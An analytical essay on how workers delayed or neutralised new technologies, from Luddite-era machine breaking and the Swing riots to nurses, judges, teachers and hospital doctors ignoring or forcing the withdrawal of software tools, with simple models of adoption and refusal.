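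Public sympathy also helped the machine breakers, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. Nottingham's corporation had about £2,000 to offer in rewards but had to admit failure. Woollen manufacturers in Rossendale, Lancashire, passed resolutions against power looms some years before workers smashed any there. Small employers often disliked machines because they favoured larger rivals, so one who went without a machine after a riot may have been afraid or may have been glad of the excuse. Hobsbawm said that nobody could determine how much of the delay was due to the workers and how much to the employers' own reluctance.

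### England and France

Horn compares Britain with France to try to show what happened where the state was less able to protect employers. On 14 July 1789, the day Parisians stormed the Bastille, several hundred woollen workers forced their way across the bridges into a manufacturing suburb of Rouen and began destroying textile machines. By the end of October, crowds in and around the city had broken more than 700 spinning jennies, including nearly all those recently bought in Britain or built to British designs.

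The effect of machine breaking on decisions is clearest in Troyes, in Champagne. On 9 September 1789 a crowd murdered the mayor, whom placards had accused of favouring machines, and wrecked several new ones. The next day the city's rulers banned mechanised spinning, although the ban would put at least 800 people out of work. Leading firms quietly dropped plans to buy water-powered spinning machines and moved into linen and high-quality hand weaving. Substantial investment in machinery did not resume until the Consulate, Napoleon's government of 1799 to 1804, a delay of about ten years.

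In a petition to the National Assembly in August 1791, Troyes manufacturers said they had stopped investing because rioters often attacked machines. A dated record like this can link a decision to a threat, but the petitioners were asking for public money and had an incentive to present themselves as victims. The ban is stronger evidence, because the city imposed it one day after the riot, despite its obvious drawbacks.

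Horn compares two inventors who responded differently to machine-breaking. After English crowds destroyed James Hargreaves's spinning jennies in the 1760s, he moved to Nottinghamshire, which was already known for attacks on machinery, and set up again. Jacques Sauvade lost a metalworking shop in Saint-Étienne to a crowd in September 1789. He concluded that workers there would never accept his machines and took his fork-making business to the Vosges, in eastern France, where it flourished. Horn attributes their different choices to the state. English manufacturers expected the government to defend them, while French ones had seen crowds kill officials and overturn a regime.

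The contrast between the two men is suggestive, but two careers are too few to establish a general effect. Horn argues that fear of workers helped put France about a generation behind England in technology by 1815. Part of that gap must predate the machine-breaking, since the machines that crowds broke in Rouen were mostly English or copied from English models. Horn also acknowledges that war, smuggling and shortages of raw materials and skilled labour hindered French manufacturers when they tried again to mechanise under Napoleon. Two earlier historians of French industry, Charles Ballot and Frank Manuel, judged that workers' hostility had not been a serious obstacle. The evidence from Troyes counts against their view for that city, but the Revolution disrupted so much else that the national delay cannot confidently be attributed to machine-breaking.

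### The Swing riots

Threshing, the job of beating grain loose from its husks, provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income before machines took it over. A horse-powered threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-powered one about tenfold. The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830 and spread across 45 counties. They involved more than 3,000 incidents, many of them arson, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

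In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines had caused the unrest. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements mentioning the machines, added machines recorded in agricultural surveys, and matched the results with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with at least one.

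Parishes with machines might have been restless for some other reason, so the researchers used soil as an instrument. An instrument is something that affects how many machines a parish had but affects riots only through the machines. Wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh at a profit, and British farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. A parish entirely on heavy soil had on average 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with none, and 0.218 fewer riots, after adjustment for population and other differences. If soil affected riots only through machines, the effect of one machine is

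0.218 / 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots

This is far larger than the average of 0.31 riots per parish and the 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots per machine in a simple regression. Gaps in the data on machines may explain much of the difference. In a draft of *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2019) noted that rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, only 36 of which had published an advertisement for one. If the records missed machines at that rate everywhere, the 0.034 is about nine times too small and the effect of one machine is closer to 0.7 riots.

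The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. Heavy soil did not predict unrest in the decades before 1830, which is what one would expect if soil mattered only because of the machines. But Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth have pointed to Irish immigration as a further pressure on rural incomes, and Caprettini and Voth had too little data to control for it or for discontent with poor relief. Either could distort the result if it varied with the soil.

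Even a perfect version of this study would show only that machines caused riots. Its count of machines stops in July 1830, a month before the first riot, so it doesn't cover what farmers did afterwards. The soil instrument can't be used to measure the effect of riots on machines either, because soil affects how many machines farmers want whether or not anyone riots. The article's one hint of deterrence is Caprettini and Voth's warning that farmers may have bought fewer machines where they expected protest, but their evidence for this is anecdotal.

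An early version of the work did claim a delay. Caprettini and Voth (2017) wrote in the abstract of *Rage Against the Machines*, a discussion paper from that January, that technology adoption and patenting "slowed down for decades thereafter" in areas affected by the riots, but they gave no figure there for the slowdown. The claim is missing from the abstracts of the 2019 draft and the published article. It may have failed a later check, or the researchers may have cut it to keep a short article to one subject.

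The claim is hard to use without an estimate, and something other than the riots could explain such a slowdown. Riots were most common where machines had already spread. Fewer farmers in those parishes were left who might still buy one, so adoption could have slowed there anyway.

### What farmers did after 1830

Evidence about the farmers points more clearly to a delay. The agricultural historian E. J. T. Collins found that many of them put their machines aside after the riots to placate the labourers, some by choice and others on their landlords' instructions. A magistrates' clerk in Wiltshire reported that farmers had put machines that were still intact out in the open for crowds to destroy. Some magistrates recommended that farmers stop using the machines, until the Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, reminded the magistrates that the law protected machines like any other property.

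Hobsbawm considered the Swing riots the most effective machine-breaking of all, which he found paradoxical because farm labourers were so much weaker than shearmen. A special commission passed 252 death sentences. Most were not carried out, but Horn reports nineteen executions, nine of them for machine-breaking, and more than 200 machine-breakers sent to Australia. The army put down the riots, but the threshing machines did not return at once, which suggests that fear of another riot in the next few weeks was not the only thing keeping them away.

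The farmers' costs help explain this. A threshing machine saved a farmer less than its output suggests, because labourers without winter work turned to the parish for relief, which local ratepayers, including farmers, had to pay for. One Northamptonshire farmer, quoted by Collins, disliked the slowness of threshing by hand but mostly kept to it because his parish had too little work for its labourers. Farms were also harder to guard than mills, because soldiers could sleep at Rawfolds but could not watch every barn and hayrick in southern England. In the condition S > aL, S was therefore small and a was hard to reduce.

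The length of the delay is less certain. Horn says that machines did not return in anything like the same numbers across most of southern England for at least a generation. Collins describes a faster spread after 1835, only five years after the riots. Both could be right if the recovery started from a very low level, but they imply quite different delays in reaching any given level of use.

Collins links the faster spread to rising demand for farm labour and, from 1850, to workers leaving the countryside. In five Norfolk poor-law districts, the number of able-bodied men on relief fell by 20 percent between 1835 and 1840, partly because a harsher relief system introduced in 1834 gave farmers a reason to keep men employed. As winter work became easier to find, labourers lost less to threshing machines, and farmers had less to fear from using them.

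This makes it hard to tell how much of the delay the riots caused. Farmers might have bought few machines in the early 1830s anyway, since labour was cheap and plentiful. But labour had also been plentiful in the 1820s, when machines were spreading, and cheap labour does not explain why so many farmers suddenly stopped using machines they already owned. The riots probably caused that sudden stop and some of the delay that followed, while the labour market strongly affected when the machines came back.

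Collins found employers still applying the lessons of 1830 in the 1860s and beyond. In the 1840s some tried small hand-worked threshing machines, perhaps because they feared replacing too many men at once. Many farmers who brought in larger machines used them at first only for wheat, and left the barley for labourers to thresh with flails during the winter.

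## Leaving an installed tool unused: nurses, teachers and judges

The farmers who put their threshing machines aside after 1830 both owned and used them. In a hospital, school or court, managers or legislators choose a tool, but the nurses, teachers or judges who are meant to use it often have discretion over whether and how to do so in a given case. Each of them can keep working as before without coordinating with colleagues, and if enough of them do, the tool changes very little.

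Records of deployment can hide this. Let d be the share of cases in which the tool is available, which is roughly what a purchasing record shows. Let o be the share of those cases in which the professional looks at the tool's output. Let m be the share of the cases she looks at in which the output points to a different decision from the one she would have made anyway, and h the share of those in which she follows it. The share of all decisions that the tool changes is then

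d × o × m × h

Suppose a court system installs a tool for every case, so that d = 1. Judges look at the output in 40 percent of cases, it differs from their own view in a quarter of those cases, and they then follow it half the time. The tool changes 1 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.05 of decisions, or one in twenty.

A small effect doesn't prove that anyone refused. Judges who never look at the tool's advice may object to the tool or may never have heard of it. Those who look and reject the advice may do so on principle or because the advice is bad. And if the advice mostly matches what users would have decided anyway, the tool would change little even if they all followed it.

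### Nurses and computerised care plans

In the 1980s and 1990s, British hospitals installed computer systems on which nurses had to write a care plan for each in-patient and update it during treatment. Most of the nurses had never had to use a computer in their daily work. Timmons (2003) interviewed 28 ward nurses and three project managers at three general hospitals in the south of England for *Nurses resisting information technology*. His evidence on tactics comes from these interviews, not from watching nurses work, and some of it describes colleagues rather than the people interviewed.

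Only one interviewee, the sister in charge of a rehabilitation ward, had refused the system outright. She argued that physiotherapists and occupational therapists planned care there together with the nurses, so a system designed around nursing theory made no sense for them. More than two years later, the hospital still had not installed it on her ward. One person's refusal rarely keeps a tool out of a whole workplace, but she ran the ward and so refused on behalf of everyone in it. The project managers also gave way. Timmons thought they could accept an occasional defeat because they were getting what they wanted almost everywhere else.

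Other nurses used the system just enough to keep their managers happy. They described several ways of doing this:

- They created a plan when a patient arrived and then didn't update it. One nurse said a plan might still describe a patient as sedated after three days, when staff were by then trying to wake the patient up.
- They wrote on paper. One ward sister accepted this because she preferred handwritten records to none.
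- They left the computer work until later in the day, or for the next shift.
- They printed a standard plan for the patient's condition with little or no thought about the particular patient.

The last of these would count as use in any tally of completed plans. A sister described an even more superficial form of compliance, in which nurses would do everything by hand and a ward clerk would type it in afterwards. The ward would then look good, though no qualified nurse had used the system. Interviewees had heard of unqualified staff completing plans on other wards, but none admitted that it happened on her own ward.

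None of the three hospitals met its target of a full computer care plan for every in-patient, but all three kept their systems. The nursing unions took no action. Doctors have sometimes forced a hospital to remove a system, but these nurses only reduced the use of theirs.

Much of the shortfall probably came from practical obstacles rather than refusal. Most wards had only two terminals, which nurses shared with doctors and ward clerks, so a nurse who didn't use the system may have been unable to get to a terminal. One nurse spoke of up to 19 admissions a day. The terminals were usually at the nurses' station, where visitors kept interrupting, so nurses had to take notes at the bedside and then walk away to type them up. The systems were also slow and crashed. Timmons concluded that the systems' poor fit with nursing work explained the resistance better than fear of technology did.

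Earlier research on paper records supports him. Timmons cites two studies, one by Porter and one by Porter and Ryan, in which nurses who used paper neglected parts of the same planning process, including the evaluations that his interviewees skipped most often. So some of the gap would have existed even if every nurse had welcomed the computer. Attitudes at the Royal Hampshire County Hospital in Winchester, the first in Britain to install such a system, also suggest that the tool was poor. *A study of nurses' attitudes and quality of documents in computer care planning* (Newton, 1995) found that most nurses there were ambivalent beforehand and most were negative after three months, whereas fear of the unfamiliar would more likely have eased with practice.

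Some nurses did object to the idea behind the systems. They thought standard plans took the individual patient out of nursing and that colleagues were losing the ability to plan care themselves. One project manager suspected that complaints about crashes were an excuse, because the faults seemed to clear up whenever she visited the ward. Timmons did not try to find out whether she was right, so it is unknown how much of the shortfall was due to refusal.

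### Teachers who use a different tool

Schools can also use a technology in ways its buyers didn't intend. The education researcher Justin Reich and his colleagues analysed more than 180,000 wikis, websites that a class can edit together, from American public schools. Teachers in affluent schools often had students build the pages jointly, while poorer schools mainly used wikis to store information. Both uses would count as adoption if researchers measured only the number of wikis.

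Reich's finding appears in *Relief or displacement?* (2025), a study of generative AI by Dangol, Bowers and colleagues. They interviewed 22 teachers in a large American district that had bought a subscription to MagicSchool AI, a platform for teachers, and had been encouraging staff to try such tools since 2023. Of the 17 teachers who reported how often they used generative AI, 12 used it at least a few times a week and only one used it rarely. The district's director of educational technology sent the invitations, so the group probably contained a larger share of enthusiasts than the district as a whole.

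Twenty-one teachers listed the tools they used. Eight left out MagicSchool, the tool their employer provided, but all eight listed ChatGPT. If those lists are complete, the eight would appear as non-users in MagicSchool's records even though they had adopted generative AI. They left MagicSchool unused because they preferred, or at least already had, something else. This kind of non-use could hurt MagicSchool, but it doesn't slow the spread of AI in schools.

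Some of the teachers who held back told Dangol and colleagues that they had no time to learn a new tool, or that they gave up after rewriting a prompt over and over. Others liked the materials they already had. Some worried about looking lazy, and one recalled students who saw ChatGPT on the screen and said, "You're cheating." The clearest refusals came from a few who objected to the water and energy that AI consumes.

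Even the teachers who objected to AI still used it to some extent. One science teacher, who claimed to be perhaps the school's most vocal opponent of AI, on environmental grounds, used it about once a week. This teacher had not heard of anyone actively trying to change administrators' minds. Another teacher cut back after learning about AI's water use but did not stop.

A better version of a tool can win back teachers who stopped using it because of its quality, but it will do little to win back those who object to data centres' use of water. One social studies teacher had to describe graphs in words because the software could not read images, and then rewrote most of the test questions it produced. In Indiana's trial of five AI platforms in 2023 and 2024, teachers reported awkward software, uneven coverage of subjects and too little training.

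The district also raised use without requiring it. One teacher had hesitated until the district's campaign reassured her that she wouldn't get into trouble. Another became more willing to experiment because a course on the tools counted towards a pay rise. They had held back out of caution and lack of time rather than opposition.

### Judges who never looked

Judges have more discretion than nurses or teachers. According to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), most American courts guide that discretion with software that estimates, from past cases, how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Courts with very large caseloads adopted the software partly because judges had little time or information.

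Pennsylvania's legislature ordered a similar tool for sentencing in 2010, and the state's sentencing commission launched it in July 2020. The tool adds up points for characteristics such as age, gender and earlier convictions. Defendants under 21 get five points for age and those over 49 get none. Totals run from 0 to 18. The judge's sentencing form shows "Additional Information" if the total is low or high, and "NA" if it is in the middle. "Additional Information" is a suggestion that the judge order a report on the defendant's background, which might help the judge find people suited to a sentence other than prison.

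Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five Pennsylvania counties after approaching 86. Only two said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected whether they ordered a report. Judges who agree to discuss risk tools are probably more interested in them than most, so use among the rest may have been lower still. The commission's figures, which don't depend on who agreed to talk, also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports. The tool launched in the early months of the pandemic, which makes a before-and-after comparison less reliable, but the figures are consistent with the interviews.

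Pennsylvania's tool was available in every eligible case from its first month, but Pruss's evidence suggests that the share of the state's judges who really used it may never have come close to half. An outside review in 2019 had assumed that every judge would follow the tool when it projected how the tool would even out differences between counties.

Few of these judges were strictly refusing the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where on the form the recommendation appeared. One did not believe the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The pandemic disrupted the six months of training the commission had planned, and judges did not always give training their full attention. One was attending an online session in the background while talking to Pruss.

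Most judges who knew about the tool thought it was useless. It advised them on whether to order a report, and they already had settled habits about that. Nearly half did not find the reports helpful. In Philadelphia and Allegheny, the state's two most populous counties, the reports contained things a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. They could also take 60 days or more to prepare, and one judge was unwilling to keep a defendant in jail for eight extra weeks on a computer's advice.

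The judges usually raised objections of principle later in the conversation. About half worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity, and others mentioned racial bias or the value of experience. One said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot." But a narrow majority supported risk tools at some stage of a criminal case, and most said they followed the state's sentencing guidelines, which also limit their discretion. Even among four outspoken supporters of risk tools, only one regularly consulted this tool. Another supporter preferred a more detailed tool from Ohio that the county's probation officers already used, much as the eight teachers preferred ChatGPT.

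Pruss attributes part of the tool's uselessness to an organised campaign. Between 2017 and 2019 the commission received more than 100 public testimonies, overwhelmingly hostile, from civil liberties groups, academics and community organisations. Probation officers also objected, because they expected to have to write the extra reports. The law required the commission to produce a tool, so it removed the most controversial parts one at a time. An earlier version gave judges the risk score and a chart comparing the defendant with others, but the final version had only the two-word label.

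If she is right, organised opposition narrowed the tool until it had little to offer, which led judges to ignore it for reasons of their own. More than half of the judges said they would have liked different information, such as how the tool calculated risk or how various sentences affect reoffending, and some might have used a fuller version. Hannah Sassaman, a Philadelphia organiser who had fought the tool, described the weakened version as considerably less damaging.

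The opponents had less influence on the date. Ten years passed between the legislature's order and the launch, but the hostile hearings took up only about the last three. Opposition inside the courts and the commission may have caused some earlier delay. Nobody has estimated how long the commission would have needed without opposition.

Judges' neglect didn't lead to withdrawal either. The tool satisfied the legislature's order whether or not anyone read it, and an unread label causes few complaints. A probation officer who had feared many requests for reports was relieved when they didn't come. Pruss thinks neglect should count against such tools, since they take years and public money to develop and change nothing. That argument could eventually help to get a tool withdrawn, but somebody would have to present it to the legislature, which a judge doesn't do by quietly ignoring a form.

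### Judges who looked and then went back to old habits

In two other states, risk scores changed decisions for a while. One was Kentucky, which made risk assessments mandatory for bail decisions in 2011. Over the following months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to research by the law professor Megan Stevenson reported in The Intercept (2020). By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

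Every judge still had to have a risk assessment, so recorded deployment was as high as ever while the tool's effect shrank from 13 points to less than 6.5. Ashley Spalding, a policy researcher in Kentucky, told The Intercept that judges were overriding the findings. Unlike many judges in Pennsylvania, these judges must have known about the tool, because their decisions had changed when it arrived. Some may have decided that it was wrong too often. Others may have gone back to their old habits without making a deliberate choice. Release figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

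Professionals who ignore a tool do not necessarily protect the people it is used on. Pruss cites evidence that Kentucky judges set aside lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened racial gaps in release.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the use of risk scores in felony sentencing in Virginia. Defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, so the scores had some influence. Pruss notes that sentences differed sharply between defendants just above and just below the cutoff for low risk. Because these defendants were nearly alike, the difference is hard to explain unless judges were reading the low-risk label. Over time, though, judges appeared to use the scores less.

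The Virginia judges were partly disagreeing with the score. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the tool rated them as riskier, and following it would have meant longer sentences for them. Judges regularly departed from it, which reduced that harm along with some of the possible benefits. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, and they attribute this partly to judges' discretion. It's therefore hard to tell whether the judges were abandoning a good tool or a bad one, because small benefits can be a result of users ignoring a tool as well as their reason for ignoring it.

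An override rate, the share of cases in which a professional departs from a recommendation, is a poor measure of refusal because it doesn't show whether the professional read the recommendation. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) cites a federal court's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial services department's recommendations to release defendants as much as 66 percent of the time. A judge who releases 40 percent of defendants and never reads a recommendation will depart from 60 percent of the recommendations to release, if the department's choices are unrelated to hers. A second judge could reach the same figure by reading every recommendation and disagreeing with most of them. A third might never read any and still rarely depart from them, because she and the department think alike.

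### Family doctors and AI

The same difficulty affects claims about medical AI. In 2025 few general practices in Britain had adopted AI, despite heavy investment and the National Health Service's "digital-first" strategy. In *Resistance to Change as a Diagnostic Insight*, Sides (2025) argues that the usual explanations, such as poor infrastructure and lack of training, overlook resistance among the people expected to use AI.

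The evidence for this comes from interviews in the summer of 2024 with six academic experts on resistance to organisational change. They described three overlapping kinds of resistance. People resist for logical reasons when a tool solves none of their problems, for social reasons when someone above them imposes it, and for psychological reasons when they fear losing skill, autonomy or a sense of purpose. Like Bauer, who compared resistance to pain, Sides treats all three as useful signals of a mismatch between the tool and the work, and recommends involving clinicians from the design stage.

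The experts' account is plausible, and the first kind closely matches what nurses and judges said about their own tools. But it doesn't show how many family doctors had an AI tool and chose not to use it. If most practices had never bought one, their doctors mainly didn't use AI because they had no access to it. The interviews also don't show how much resistance mattered compared with the infrastructure and training problems that Sides considers overrated. According to the study, people can use talk of resistance to stall a useful change, and managers can dismiss it when it is inconvenient.

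A hospital or practice could learn more from its own records if they showed how many clinicians have access to the tool, how often they open it, how often they change or reject its output, and whether they were right to do so. Suppose a diagnostic tool is wrong in 10 percent of cases. A doctor who catches every mistake and accepts everything else is using the tool as well as possible, and has an override rate of 10 percent. A doctor who rejects one result in ten at random has the same rate. An override is evidence of refusal only if the doctor would have rejected the advice whatever it was, and the override rate doesn't show that.

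### When managers can close the gap

Police officers and court staff often react to prediction software in similar ways but face different pressure to use it. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2020) draws on long periods of fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. Staff at both feared that software would devalue their experience and let managers watch them more closely. Some stalled, and others obscured the data, which can mean feeding a system information that makes it useless. Most of these acts were deliberate, so they are a much clearer case of refusal than the behavior of the Pennsylvania judges who couldn't find the label on the form.

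Police officers were under more direct pressure to use the software than the legal staff, who could ignore it without consequences. Brayne and Christin attribute this to the two organisations' hierarchies. A police officer has a chain of supervisors who can check the work, but nobody supervises a judge's reasoning in the same way. Many of the nurses were in a position closer to that of the police officers, but their project managers chose not to press them very hard.

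Managers can most easily raise o, the share of cases in which staff look at the tool, by logging who opens it or removing the alternative. The British hospitals kept paper forms available, and nurses went back to them. Removing the forms would have made more nurses use the computers, but with two terminals per ward it would also have lengthened the queues and left staff with nothing to write on when the system crashed.

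Logging works less well once staff know what the log counts. The nurses who printed standard plans, and the clerks who might have typed in other people's notes, would have produced excellent figures. If people resist partly because they dislike surveillance, as the police did, more surveillance may lead them to work harder at obscuring the data. A log is most useful when it records the work itself, but a hospital can check whether a nurse has opened a care plan far more easily than whether she thought about the patient while writing it.

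Raising h, the share of disagreements in which the professional gives way, is harder. An employer who orders staff to follow the tool takes away their discretion and will probably have to answer for the tool's mistakes. For judges, the law may forbid such an order. Discretion can also move to less visible parts of an organisation, as Brayne and Christin found with prediction tools. Pruss found that in one Pennsylvania county, probation officers' reports even recommended a sentence. A judge there could ignore every risk score and still read a recommendation from an officer who had used one.

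Managers can also fix whatever is wrong with the tool. More terminals, a clearer form or enough time for training would get people who never objected to the tool to use it. Fewer people would then leave it unused, and a much larger share of those who did would be refusing it.

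## When a system cannot run without the people who refuse it

The British nurses who neglected their computerised care plans never forced a hospital to remove the software. Patients still got care, and managers could put up with poor records for years. Managers have to act much sooner when staff refuse openly and the hospital cannot treat patients without them.

The number of refusers this takes depends on how many people the employer can spare or replace. Suppose a system needs k people to run, n people now do the job, and the employer could find s willing substitutes in time. If r people refuse, the system stops once n − r + s falls below k. The smallest number of refusers who can stop it is therefore

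n + s − k + 1

A ward that employs ten nurses and needs eight cannot run if three refuse and no substitutes are available. If an agency can send five nurses, eight would have to refuse to shut the ward.

Both s and r depend on timing. An employer with six months to recruit can find more substitutes than one with six hours. If people refuse one at a time, the employer can replace each of them before the next one acts, so acting together matters even when every refuser is hard to replace.

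### Doctors at Cedars-Sinai

In October 2002 Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, the largest private hospital in the western United States, began requiring doctors to type their orders for drugs and tests into a program it had written itself, instead of writing them on paper. On 17 January 2003, more than 400 doctors confronted the administrators at a staff meeting. They voted almost unanimously to urge the hospital to halt the system until it had fixed the problems, according to an Associated Press story reprinted in DocNotes' *Cedars-Sinai Medical Center suspends CPOE* (2003). The hospital suspended the system the following week.

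Many doctors complained about how long it took to enter orders. A lung specialist quoted in NBC News' *Cedars-Sinai doctors cling to pen and paper* said orders he used to scribble in three minutes now took 30 to 40. The program also rejected misspelled drug names. Doctors complained most about its automatic warnings, which kept interrupting them over routine decisions. Some of the warnings were probably useful, since doctors abandoned 35 percent of the orders that set one off. One veteran doctor had been prescribing ten times the right dose of a drug for 20 years, and nurses had corrected it every time without telling him.

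About 2,000 doctors, many of them in private practice, had the right to treat patients at Cedars-Sinai. The hospital depended on them to bring in patients and could not give them orders as it could its employees. The reports don't mention any threat to take patients elsewhere, but the administrators must have known the doctors could do so. The hospital could hardly manage without 400 of them, whereas five or ten objectors would probably have achieved little.

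The board put electronic ordering on hold until at least 2006, according to California Healthline's *Cedars-Sinai Will Not Restart Computer Physician Order Entry System Before 2006*. Electronic ordering returned on 2 March 2012, just over nine years after the suspension. Darren Dworkin, the hospital's chief information officer, told HIStalk (2012) that use passed 90 percent on the first weekend. This time Cedars-Sinai had bought a commercial system, included doctors and nurses in the design sessions, and installed the system in seven phases.

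The doctors' refusal may not have caused all nine years of delay. Dworkin conceded that the first system "was not great software", and the federal official in charge of health computing said that up to 30 percent of such projects fail. Cedars-Sinai might have scrapped the program a year or two later even without a revolt. But Dworkin also said that the hospital deliberately took a long time to choose the replacement because of the 2003 failure.

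The share of American hospitals that had electronic ordering with built-in safety checks rose from 2.7 percent in 2003 to 95.6 percent in 2016, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *EHRs partially or completely implemented in 99% of US hospitals*. Becker's *44% of hospitals had EHRs in 2012* reports that among hospitals with electronic records, the share using electronic ordering for drugs rose from 27 percent in 2008 to 72 percent in 2012, which puts the halfway point in about 2010 or 2011. Cedars-Sinai had started well ahead of almost every other hospital, but it returned to electronic ordering a year or two later than the typical hospital adopted it.

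The delay was probably longer than that year or two, because a hospital as keen on computers as Cedars-Sinai would presumably have adopted a working system early. By March 2014 it had reached the top level of a national scale of record automation, which only 2.9 percent of American hospitals had reached at the end of 2013, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Cedars-Sinai receives Stage 7 Award from HIMSS* (2014). A delay of several years seems likely, and nine years is the upper limit.

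Federal subsidies make the comparison harder to read. Under a law passed in 2009, the government paid hospitals about $21 billion to adopt electronic records. University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) describes a comparison of hospitals that could get the money with hospitals that could not. Yearly gains in adoption rose from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points in the first group and from 0.1 to 3.3 in the second. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the subsidies added

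(14.2 − 3.2) − (3.3 − 0.1) = 7.8 points a year

Without the subsidies, the typical hospital would have adopted later, and Cedars-Sinai's return in 2012 might have looked early. Dworkin called the subsidy programme a "side trip" from a plan that was already well under way. If he was right, the subsidies sped up adoption at other hospitals more than at his own.

Cedars-Sinai became a cautionary tale, but little evidence suggests that it slowed adoption elsewhere. Other hospitals mostly blamed cost. An ordering system for an average-sized hospital cost an estimated $7.9 million to install and $1.34 million a year to run, according to California Healthline's *Few Hospitals Installing Computerized Order Entry Systems*. In 2009, more than 70 percent of hospitals without electronic records still said they lacked the capital, according to BenefitsPRO's *Lack of funds hinder HIT* (2009).

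### How separate complaints became joint refusal

The Cedars-Sinai reports contain little about how 400 doctors came to act together. Lapointe and Rivard (2005), in *Clinical Information Systems*, traced that process at three Canadian hospitals, using interviews, documents and observation. At all three, people who liked the new system far outnumbered those who disliked it, but doctors still ended its use at two of them.

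One new community hospital had planned to do without paper. Managing records on the computer took doctors up to two hours a day, and at first they grumbled about this individually. Then the hospital added a module in which only doctors could enter orders for care. Doctors were used to giving these orders aloud, but some nurses now refused to remove a drip or take blood until a doctor had entered the order. The doctors began to see the software as a threat to their standing and complained together to the chief executive.

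When six doctors refused to use the system, the hospital's board barred them from admitting patients. Other doctors threatened to leave, and some resigned. The emergency department could no longer function, so the provincial health ministry dismissed the chief executive and took control of the hospital. Nurses who wanted to keep the system had called a meeting that drew between 160 and 200 people, but the system ended up running at a quarter of its capacity. One nurse concluded that "the doctors had won again".

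Six refusers were not enough because the board was prepared to do without them. The resignations worked because an emergency department needs doctors at every hour and the hospital could not quickly replace them. The nurses had also withheld cooperation, but in support of the technology. They refused spoken orders, which made the old way of working impossible and pushed doctors onto the computer. They could do this only while the administration backed them.

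The second defeat took place on the surgical wards of a university hospital. Managers chose these wards for the pilot because the surgeons were so enthusiastic. The surgeons soon found it tedious to enter prescriptions, and managers calmed them for a while by assigning a full-time nurse to do it. But pharmacists also learned from the system that nurses had been giving patients drugs before a pharmacist had approved the prescription, and they insisted on enforcing the rule that approval come first. Eight months after the launch, the surgeons demanded that the hospital withdraw the system.

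Management threatened to give the surgeons' beds to other doctors, which would have been an effective way to replace them. The surgeons stopped admitting patients and told their colleagues not to take the beds, and their colleagues agreed. With beds empty and losses mounting, management withdrew the system from surgery less than a year after it had arrived. The surgeons were a small part of the medical staff and could not have won alone. The other doctors' support reduced s to zero in the formula above.

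At the third hospital, also a university hospital, the trainee doctors petitioned the board over a slow and awkward pharmacy module and threatened to go back to paper by a set date. Managers withdrew the module, put trainees on the committee that oversaw the repairs, and later brought it back. The trainees let their deadline pass without acting on their threat. Four years after the project began, everyone was using the system. The threat delayed and improved one module, and probably helped keep the whole system in use.

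The doctors at the two hospitals where the system failed began with separate complaints about the software. They united when they came to see it as a loss of status to nurses or pharmacists, and became much more determined when managers tried to punish them. These cases show that majority support doesn't protect a system if the minority includes people the hospital cannot replace. Lapointe and Rivard chose the hospitals partly for their differences, so we cannot infer from them how often doctors win such fights.

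### The smallpox vaccination programme

At the end of 2002 President Bush launched a campaign to vaccinate American health workers against smallpox, in case terrorists released the virus. Vaccination was voluntary, and the vaccine worked well but caused severe side effects in a small number of people. According to GAO (2003), the federal audit office, the plan was to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers within 30 days of 24 January 2003, and then up to 10 million more health and emergency workers. A spokesman for the CDC, the federal public health agency in charge, denied that 500,000 had ever been a target and attributed the number to estimates by states and cities (Government Executive, *CDC says it never aimed for 500,000 smallpox vaccinations*, 2003).

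Whatever the status of the 500,000 figure, the programme fell far short of it. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Smallpox vaccination plan behind schedule* (2003) reported that only 7,300 people had volunteered by 27 February. By 4 April the total was about 30,000. By June the weekly figure had fallen to about 100, and Relias Media's *CDC* put the totals at about 24,000 hospital workers and 11,700 public health workers, together about 7 percent of 500,000.

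The World Socialist Web Site (2003), a partisan outlet, reported that two large unions, the Service Employees International Union and AFSCME, which represents government workers, advised their members to refuse the smallpox vaccine. Several state nurses' associations, including those in California and Texas, gave the same advice. A New York Times survey in early February, cited in Relias Media's *Health care workers express concerns over smallpox immunization plans*, found that about 350 hospitals had declined to take part and hundreds more were undecided.

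The hospitals that formally declined explain only a small part of the shortfall. Each of Chicago's 34 hospitals had at least 100 candidates for vaccination, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Few Volunteer for Smallpox Vaccination*. If the 350 hospitals that declined had 100 candidates each, they would account for 35,000 of the roughly 464,000 missing vaccinations. Even with 300 each, they would account for less than a quarter. Most of the rest must have come from undecided hospitals and from workers who never volunteered. Some of those workers did not refuse, because their hospitals stayed out and gave them no chance to accept.

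A few refusers could not have stopped this programme, because the first stage needed only half a million of the several million health workers in the United States. It failed because a very large number of them stayed away.

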